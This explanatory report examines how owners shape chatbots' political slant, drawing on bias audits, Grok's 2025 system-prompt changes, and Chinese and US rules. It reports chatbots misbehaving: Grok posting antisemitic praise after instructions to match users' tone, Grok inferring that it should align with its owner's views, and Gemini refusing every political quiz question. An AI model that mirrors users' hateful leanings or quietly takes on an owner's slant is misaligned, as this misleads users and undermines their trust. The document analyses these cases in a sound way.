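# Will AI chatbots built to reflect different organisations' values fragment or broaden public opinion?

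## What is the dispute about?

An AI chatbot answers questions in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, and it often searches the web too. Technology companies own the best-known chatbots, but governments, political movements, religious bodies and media owners now offer their own, and some owners want answers that reflect their values. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Arya, from the social network Gab, are American examples. Critics fear that many such chatbots will split the public into groups that believe different facts. Defenders expect the chatbots to give people more viewpoints and better information than they had before.

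The answers to a single question show how both could be right. Researchers Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge which way the answers leaned. One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition, saying that it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The model mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter murder, and the raters judged its answer left-leaning. They judged the answer from Amazon's model Nova fairly right-leaning, according to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*.

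Suppose one person reads only Alibaba's answer and a neighbour reads only Amazon's. Both may learn true things, but different ones, and when they argue neither will know which facts the other started from. If each reads both answers instead, each meets a case for abolition and a case against it. The answers are the same in both scenarios, and neither has to contain anything false. Slant here therefore means a consistent tendency to favour one political or cultural side, whether or not the claims are true.

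### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

David Rozado, who measures political bias in language models, describes the main stages of their training in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of web documents. Viewpoints that are common in those documents probably become more likely in the model's output. At this stage the model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so companies seldom offer it to the public. They train it further on examples of good answers prepared by human contractors. In the next stage, feedback training, people or AI models standing in for them rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kinds of answer rated higher.

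Raters may introduce slant unintentionally by applying the norms of their own culture or guessing what their employer wants. Rozado found a stronger left lean in models that had gone through the later stages of training than in models trained only on web text. He acknowledges that the difference could be a measurement artefact, because the models trained only on web text often wrote incoherently and were hard to score.

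The chatbots people use add several things to the underlying model. The provider writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Even a short prompt can matter. When Hall and his colleagues prompted models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less bias in the answers. A Google model with such a prompt gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty and concluded, "There is no widespread consensus on this issue, and states remain divided". Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they retrieve, so the choice of pages affects the answer. Some offer personalisation, which means they remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user. A research group at Princeton stresses in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) that these additions make a commercial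 chatbot substantially different from the bare model that researchers usually query through code.

An owner who wants to promote a message can therefore change the chatbot's training text, the example answers, the instructions to raters, the system prompt or the sources that its search prioritises. The user sees only the answer and perhaps some links.

### Fragmentation, broadening and polarisation

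People who worry about a "divided" public may mean different things. Fragmentation means that groups within one public come to rely on different facts, sources and framings, so they share less common ground. Broadening means that people encounter more viewpoints and more accurate information than they otherwise would. Both terms describe the information people encounter and rely on, while polarisation describes what they end up thinking. Ideological polarisation is growth in the distance between groups' positions on issues, and affective polarisation is growth in dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their positions.

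Opinion can polarise ideologically without fragmenting, even as people's knowledge broadens. In an invented case, Ana and Ben are both undecided on the death penalty, at 5 on a scale from 0 (abolish) to 10 (keep), and each can answer two of ten factual questions about it. Both then read the same careful, two-sided answer from the same chatbot, and each now gets six questions right. But Ana cares most about the risk of executing an innocent person and moves to 3, while Ben cares most about what a murderer deserves and moves to 7. They are now four points apart, which is ideological polarisation. Yet each knows more (broadening), and they have more facts in common than before (no fragmentation). They might even like each other better, now that each can see the other's reasons.

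The verdict would change if Ana had learned her four new facts from a chatbot that favours abolition, and Ben had learned four different ones from a chatbot that favours executions. Their quiz scores and positions could have been exactly the same as before, but they would lack the common ground. A study that measures only opinions, or only counts correct answers, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

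### Rozado's dilemma and Hall's case for choice

Rozado doubts that slanted chatbots are safe, whether they lean the same way or different ways. If all the major ones lean the same way, society hears fewer viewpoints, which he thinks leaves it less able to solve complex problems. People also divide between those who accept the chatbots' answers as authoritative and those who see the chatbots as tools of ideological manipulation. If chatbots lean in many directions, people can pick one that confirms what they already believe, and they meet fewer opposing views. Writing in January 2025, he found that most chatbots leaned left. He thought variety might follow, because freely available models were catching up with companies' closed ones and it was becoming cheaper to adapt a model to an ideology or a religion. He proposes a chatbot that is accurate about facts and largely stays out of lawful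 disputes over values.

The fear that many slanted sources will divide the public is stronger for chatbots than it was for newspapers. A partisan newspaper prints the same front page for everyone, so opponents can read it and reply, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to one person. Hall's essay adds that people treat AI more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, which may make them more open to its political cues, and that users cannot easily see the assumptions behind an answer.

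Yet Hall also gives the other side's best argument. He told Harrison that companies could build different models to mimic different political views, and that this "lowers the stakes" because no single company then seems to dictate values to everyone. When one chatbot serves a whole country, each decision about its wording affects what everyone there hears, and somebody has to be trusted to make it. Neutrality does not remove the problem because, as Hall points out, a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is also a slant.

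American media history gives some support to the case for choice. In 1870 almost 90% of the urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised a tie to a party, so readers knew which side a paper favoured, according to the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, whom Hall's essay cites. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were scarce and the market could not be relied on to carry every argument. Chatbots do not compete for a fixed number of frequencies. Critics also held that the doctrine narrowed debate by leading broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects altogether.

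Rozado's point about distrust can also be used to argue for chatbots with different values. Someone who thinks a shared chatbot is manipulative will learn little from it, but might accept an unwelcome fact from a chatbot with familiar values. But slanted chatbots may not deliver unwelcome facts, and Hall does not assume that they do. Right after arguing for choice, he asks whether it is good or bad if the AI that people choose for its values only tells them what they already believe.

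The two sides disagree about whether people will consult one chatbot or several, and about how much a chatbot that reflects its user's values leaves out. Agreeing on how slanted today's chatbots are would not settle either question.

### What the fragmentation argument needs

For slanted chatbots to fragment a public, four things have to be true together.

1. Chatbots differ. Their answers have to lean apart on questions that people really ask, and do so consistently. If they all lean the same way, it hardly matters which one a person picks.
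2. People sort among them. Left and right have to choose different chatbots. If both camps use the same products in the same proportions, a slant may move the whole public in one direction, but it does not give the camps different sources.
3. The differences last or grow. Companies might drift towards a bland middle to keep the largest audience. Or each might use its own customers' ratings in feedback training and so move closer to what those customers already think.
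4. Conversations change what people believe, in directions that leave the groups with less in common. Some researchers claim the reverse, that chatbots undo the divisive effects of social media.

Any sorting would start from a market with one dominant product. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found in February 2026 that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. The shares for the seven chatbots in the question add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults used any chatbot, so the average user had more than two. People could therefore compare answers if they asked more than one chatbot the same question.

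The links depend on one another, so weakness in one shrinks the whole effect. Suppose that 40% of adults consult chatbots about politics, that a quarter of those choose one that leans their way, and that its answers push such a user 4 points further from the other side on a 100-point scale. Averaged over all adults, the shift is 0.4 × 0.25 × 4, or 0.4 points. If only 8% consult chatbots about politics, it is 0.08 points. The 40% and 8% are the highest and lowest estimates in circulation for the use of AI for election information in the United States, and the other inputs are made up. A small average shift could still include a large one among a few committed activists, and it could build up over years of daily use.

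### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Algorithms+Elections Project gives the range of 8% to 40% and attributes it to how the question is asked. The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic non-profit, and the Carter Center. The 8% comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, reported in Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The survey ran from 12 to 18 October, about three weeks before the midterms. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots for information about those elections, so someone who had asked ChatGPT about tariffs or immigration law, but not about the vote, had no reason to say yes.

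Other surveys used broader wording. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers how often people get news from chatbots. For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults about using AI to learn about politics in general. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a Change Research poll on what voters expected to do.

| Survey | What counted as use | Share |
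| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Green, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Using chatbots to get news | 13% of adults |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, May 2026 | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% of voters |
| Haner, August 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% of adults |
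| Haner, August 2026 | The same, with "rarely" included | 35% of adults |
| Hall's essay, 2025 | Asking ChatGPT about politics | about 20% of Americans |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Ever using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | up to 44% of adults (56% said never) |

Pew's two surveys on news offer the most useful comparison, because Pew ran both on the same panel. In February, 13% said they used chatbots to get news. In August, 35% said they did so at least rarely. Use was growing, but probably not that fast, since the share who got news from chatbots at least sometimes had risen only from 9% to 15% in a year. Much of the gap must come from offering "rarely" as an answer, which picks up people who would not otherwise call themselves users. Taken together, all these figures suggest that about one American adult in twelve turned to a chatbot for the midterms, while a third or more get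 some news or political information from one now and then.

Even the small group that used chatbots for the elections mostly wanted facts. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, according to Fingerlakes1.com's report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty percent, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

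Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, race by race, after telling it that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes his experience and also quotes Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University. Batista warned that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

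All these surveys may miss the most common way people see AI answers, which is in the summary at the top of a page of search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in Pew's 2025 survey. Few people are likely to pick a search engine for the politics of its summaries, so this exposure, which is larger than any in the table, is closer to Rozado's picture of one shared source than to a market in which everyone chooses a chatbot to suit their own taste.

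## Who builds chatbots with their own values, and how?

Owners who want a chatbot with particular politics do not always get one. Elon Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning, according to PolitiFact. Two conservative social networks, Gab and Donald Trump's Truth Social, now offer chatbots called Arya and Truth Search. In late 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave two political quizzes to these three chatbots and four mainstream ones (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama). Only Arya came out on the right in both, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

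### Three conservative chatbots on two quizzes

The Political Compass Test scores people's economic and social views separately, based on how strongly they agree with 62 statements. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz uses 16 questions to place people in groups that run from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The Brookings researchers asked each question three times, always in a new chat, and used the most frequent answer. If a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five times to pick one of the options.

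Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both Compass scales and a "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or refused. But its answers to 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%) changed between repetitions, and it garbled some options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree". Almost all its answers were conservative, so much of the variation was probably in how strongly it took a side.

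Truth Search cited only a few outlets, all conservative, yet it scored left of centre on both Compass scales and was classed as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Compass since David Rozado's earlier tests, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". xAI may have changed Grok's answers on certain subjects without giving it a consistent outlook, or such quizzes may measure a chatbot's politics badly. Brookings calls them an imperfect proxy, and people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Large audits of slant use more natural questions.

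### Governments as rule-makers and builders

China regulates the values of chatbots that companies offer to the mainland public. Article 4 of the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official Communist Party list that includes patriotism and harmony. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

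A more technical national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. An earlier version, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the content of the training text, a library of keywords, a bank of test questions and a separate bank for testing refusals. The authorities therefore check both a model's training text and its answers. It is less clear how strictly they do this. In an introduction to the final standard, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translators doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

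The United States has no comparable rule for the public market. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be truthful about facts, neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so the order treats a disclosed slant more leniently than a hidden one. However, its examples of ideological distortion all come from one side, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism.

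The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how to carry out such orders, set modest minimum requirements. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request a vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies ask about system prompts only if they decide they need more information. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

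In October 2026 two large federal buyers took different approaches to the "unbiased AI principles". The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed most mentions of them from its contract clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may still suspend a model's use at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content" or anything else it chooses, so vendors cannot know in advance exactly what would fail. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the original principles is mandatory and gave them standard contract wording.

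Companies often sell agencies the same models that the public uses, so these conditions could influence ordinary chatbots too. Brookings found no sign of this influence by late 2025. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered its questions still leaned left.

Elsewhere, companies and research groups have built national or regional models. Germany's OpenGPT-X project designed Teuken to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. The Emirati company G42 built Jais, and Saudi Arabia's SILMA AI built Silma, both chiefly for Arabic. Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, has GigaChat. These builders may care as much about the quality of the language as about politics, but they also gain control over the later stages of training.

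### Religious assistants and mass-market products

Religious assistants are usually designed to be faithful to a body of texts. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholicism from Church documents and cites them. Ansari, an Islamic assistant, draws on the Quran and collections of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings. Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, gave its chatbot the character of a priest, Father Justin, in April 2024. The organisation made the character a layman within days, after users complained that the chatbot claimed to be a real priest and offered absolution. People who open such an assistant know whose values it reflects. Its answers can still have political consequences, for instance on abortion or the treatment of migrants.

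Companies that sell to everyone have a commercial reason to avoid offence. In the Brookings test, Gemini refused every question, however often the researchers insisted, and said that as an AI it had no political beliefs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, with added context, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mostly refused. OpenAI tells ChatGPT in its published rules to "assume an objective point of view", and says that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, and Brookings complains that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose too little about how they measure bias.

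Contracts with news organisations may also affect what a user reads. On the day of the 2024 US election, a reporter for Fortune (2024) asked ChatGPT's search feature about polls in the swing states. The overview relied on one outlet, Business Insider, with links to other sources. Business Insider's owner, Axel Springer, had signed a licensing deal with OpenAI the year before, but one answer is not enough to show that the deal determined the source. Perplexity, an AI search company, used data from the Associated Press and the non-profit Democracy Works for its own election pages.

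Advertising gives companies another reason for caution. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence answers or appear near political conversations. Such a promise covers direct influence, but a company could still steer its chatbot away from subjects that make advertisers nervous.

### Changing the training text

An owner who chooses the training text determines what information the model learns and which claims, words and associations it is likely to produce. This is the most expensive route, because the owner has to gather an enormous amount of text and train a model on it from scratch. Small political or religious groups normally adapt someone else's model instead.

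The effect of changing a model's training data is also hard to predict. Brookings attributes the left lean of mainstream chatbots partly to their reliance on Reddit and Wikipedia. An owner could leave both out, but the model would then lose much of what it might have learned from them about subjects such as chemistry and cooking. Chinese regulators still try to filter training data. A draft standard for this data, which CSET also translated, lists content that violates the socialist core values as its first risk. Even after filtering, a model may reach an unwelcome conclusion from the facts that remain.

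### Retraining on preferred answers

Training on example answers and the feedback training that follows change which of many possible answers a model tends to give. Both need people to write or rate answers, but they take far less computing than the first stage. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 43 models and found that neither size nor openness predicted a model's politics well. They suspect that the developer's choices in later training and the institutional setting matter more, which would fit Rozado's results.

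Brookings attributes Arya's conservative answers, which no other chatbot in the test matched, to further training. That training may also have made Arya inconsistent and jumbled its words, though a weaker underlying model could produce the same faults. If a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, those users can also shift its answers in ways the company never intended.

### Rewriting the system prompt: Grok in July 2025

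A system prompt changes a chatbot's instructions without changing the trained model. An owner can rewrite it in minutes at almost no cost, and restore the old version just as fast. In July 2025, xAI rewrote its chatbot's system prompt and then restored the old version.

The month before, Grok had told a user of X, Musk's social network, that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support the claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 6 July the prompt included an instruction to be "politically incorrect". With the May prompt, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok was also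 newly instructed to assume that some media information was biased, according to Fortune (2025). It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline and apologised. The company blamed an update that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

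xAI traced the posts to three instructions, according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). One was that Grok is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two, about style, were to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company had an interest in presenting the posts as an accident, but if its explanation is right, two instructions with no political content helped produce extreme political posts.

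On 11 July xAI instructed Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. Three days earlier Grok had called the number of genders "potentially infinite", but it now called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response". The next day's version named low fertility instead, according to Brookings. On 15 July xAI went back to a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

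*New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok using its successive prompts. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved right, mainly on the government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A business version that ran without xAI's editorial instructions answered much more neutrally. Brookings thinks further training most likely caused Grok's shift, but the *Times* recreated old versions of Grok by swapping prompts, so the prompts must account for much of the shift it measured.

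Another drawback of speed is that very few people need to agree to a change. In May 2025, a single xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until the company disabled it.

xAI still promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", Miller reports. Musk posted screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude said yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Musk chose these screenshots, so they are a poor sample of the chatbots' answers, but they are good evidence of what he wants to sell.

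The philosopher Dan Williams thinks the steering has largely failed. According to a summary by Hvylya, he points to research in which Grok, using web search, roughly agreed with professional fact-checkers and flagged Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. If he is right, owners may find it easier to change a chatbot's answers on disputed values than on checkable facts.

### Restricting the sources

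An owner can steer the facts and framing in a chatbot's answers by limiting its web search to approved outlets. This costs little beyond the search system and any licence fees, but it also narrows the range of questions the chatbot can answer well. When Brookings asked Truth Search about public funding for independent broadcasters, only one of the articles it cited was about public broadcasting. Others were about the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

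Truth Search's left-leaning quiz results show how this approach can fail. Truth Search runs on Perplexity's engine, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had retrained it to be conservative. A quiz question about values does not need a source, so the model can answer from its training and then attach the approved links. A reader who checks those links may think the answer is more conservative than it is.

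The sources a chatbot consults can also give it a slant that nobody specified. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's position first. xAI attributed this to the model inferring that it should align with the company or its owner, and added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" (The Decoder, 2025).

A test from October 2026 suggests that sources matter more when the question depends on facts the model lacks. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told Grok to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. The results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.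 These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

The web pages may not explain Grok's choices. A model without web access may lack information about who is running for a seat in Ohio, in which case refusing is sensible. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests. A better test would give Grok a balanced set of pages on the same races and check whether the 92% figure fell.

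### Do models share their creators' ideology?

Most builders never announce a political aim, so their values have to be inferred from their chatbots' answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* without asking any model for its opinion. They had 19 models describe each of 3,991 politically relevant people, from activists and presidents to economists, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and rated, on a five-point scale, how positive the writer seemed to be about the person. The researchers had tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, so they could see which causes were common among the people a model described most positively.

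The largest difference was between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation between models and languages. Gemini, and Teuken when answering in French and Spanish, were far towards the progressive end, while the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the conservative nationalist end. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese were much less favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

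Models from the same country also differed. Alibaba's Qwen had a more international outlook, while the model from Baidu, which aims at the Chinese market, was more supportive of China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Among the American models, Gemini and Grok were furthest apart, with Grok more favourable to people who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than they resembled Gemini. This fits poorly with the study's title, since few people would say those two companies share Musk's politics. The study also used Grok 1.5, which predates the changes of July 2025.

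Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they train their models. The scores are also uncertain because each model graded its own descriptions. Two models could describe an activist equally warmly and still score differently because one grades tone more harshly. The large differences between regions would probably remain if one judge graded every description, but some of the smaller ones might not.

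Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, concedes that the effects may be small in isolation but expects them to matter because so many people will use the models. He told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that choosing a model means choosing "a particular ideological lens". The models' answers also varied with the language of the question. On average, they described people who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union more positively in Russian, and advocates of equality and minority rights more positively in English, French and Spanish. Two people who ask the same chatbot about the same politician, one in Russian and the other in English, may therefore get different descriptions.

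## How different are the answers that competing chatbots give?

The best-known chatbots answer most political questions similarly. In American tests most of them lean left, and they differ more in how often they present both sides than in which side they favour. Grok departs from the others on a few subjects, such as migration, and Arya can be far more extreme than any of them. The amount of variety researchers find also depends on their methods. In the summer of 2026, one test ranked an OpenAI model the most one-sided of six, while another ranked an OpenAI model the most balanced of six.

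### Three ways to measure slant

The easiest way to compare chatbots' politics is to give them quizzes. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. In Germany, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular questionnaire that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions. The models, especially the larger ones, gave answers that best matched left-leaning parties, and their answers changed with the language of the questions.

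Political quizzes produce scores that are easy to compare but not very stable. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that political scores shift substantially with the answer format. Models may also choose an option because of its place in the list. Once researchers correct for this, answers to political surveys can become statistically random. Quiz scores also may not predict other behaviour. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found no significant link between models' positions on such tests and the errors they made when classifying politically biased text.

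Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, whose study included the death penalty question, relied on ordinary readers instead. Their 10,007 participants compared anonymous answers side by side and made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Readers can notice a loaded tone or a missing argument, which a quiz cannot detect. But their ratings measure how an answer comes across, and Hall admits that people may find a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. American readers also apply American standards, so they might call a case for public health insurance left-wing when most Swedes would find it unremarkable. Surveys of this size also cost too much to repeat with every new model.

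Researchers can also have a chatbot write texts and then label them according to fixed rules. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 kinds of writing request from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. A language model then labelled each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour to wholly against. The tasks resemble what people ask for, and each issue has so many texts that a single odd answer makes little difference. However, the labels show only which side a text takes, so an essay that argues both sides feebly or gets its facts wrong can still count as balanced. The labelling model also makes mistakes, although in *IssueBench* it almost never confused support with opposition.

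### The American tests

Readers in the Westwood study judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in seven. Readers saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models so close to neutral that the difference could have been due to chance. They rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, so a customer who chose its chatbot, Grok, in 2025 to avoid a left lean would not have avoided it, in most readers' view.

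A year later, The Washington Post put the same questions to six newer models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper limited each answer to 30 words and noted whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and electing the president by popular vote. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources.

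Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still presented only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. On trans rights it presented only the right-leaning position, which Musk shares. The Decoder takes this as a sign that xAI intervened on particular subjects, which would fit the company's record of editing Grok's instructions.

OpenAI and Google both told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room to add context. The 30-word limit probably made the answers more one-sided than the ones people normally get, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini fit both sides into the same space. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, since the Post asked every question five times and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

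OpenAI's models were the most slanted and Google's the least in both American tests, but DeepSeek went from nearly neutral in 2025 to 70% one-sided in 2026. DeepSeek may have changed its model, or readers may find an answer fair because of its measured tone even when it contains only one side's arguments.

### The Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested much longer texts in another language and party system. The researchers combined 107 proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that help Swedes pick a party, with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to social media captions. They worded each request in three ways, one neutral, one asking for a text in favour and one asking for a text against. They sent all 24,717 requests to each of six models, for a total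 of 148,302.

The researchers scored each text from +2 (wholly in favour of the proposal) to −2 (wholly against) and averaged the scores. Given neutral requests to write about introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and it refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, Grok averaged −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. A user could still have received either side from Grok, depending on the kind of text requested.

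The researchers measured how alike two models were by calculating the correlation between their scores on all 107 proposals. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table shows these results next to the Post's.

| Company | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, US test | Proposals with mostly balanced texts, Swedish test | Average correlation with the other five, Swedish test |
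| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 of 107 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 of 107 | 0.81 |
| Gab (Arya) | 50% | – | – |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 of 107 | 0.82 |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 9 of 107 | 0.63 |
| Google | 7% | 43 of 107 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | – | 22 of 107 | 0.79 |

OpenAI's model came out at opposite ends of the two tests. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because the Post asked direct questions about what the country should do, while the Swedish requests were for texts such as essays and memos, which could run to several hundred words and so left more room for qualifications. The tests may also have used different versions of the model. Any description of how balanced ChatGPT is therefore needs to specify the task.

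In the Swedish test, Grok differed from the other chatbots mainly on a few subjects. It was much more supportive of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03), and more supportive of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

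The press release's title should not be taken too literally. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but Grok was almost equally close to the conservative Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. The measure also favours moderate parties. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, and so would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions.

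A more serious problem with the scores is that even the neutral requests stated a proposal, for example that Sweden should adopt the euro, and the models tended to write in its favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which is roughly the opposite political position. They seem to have followed the wording. Grok opposed the third gender and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), so its conservatism on this subject is harder to attribute to the wording. Another Google model assigned the labels, and the researchers have not finished checking them against human judgment.

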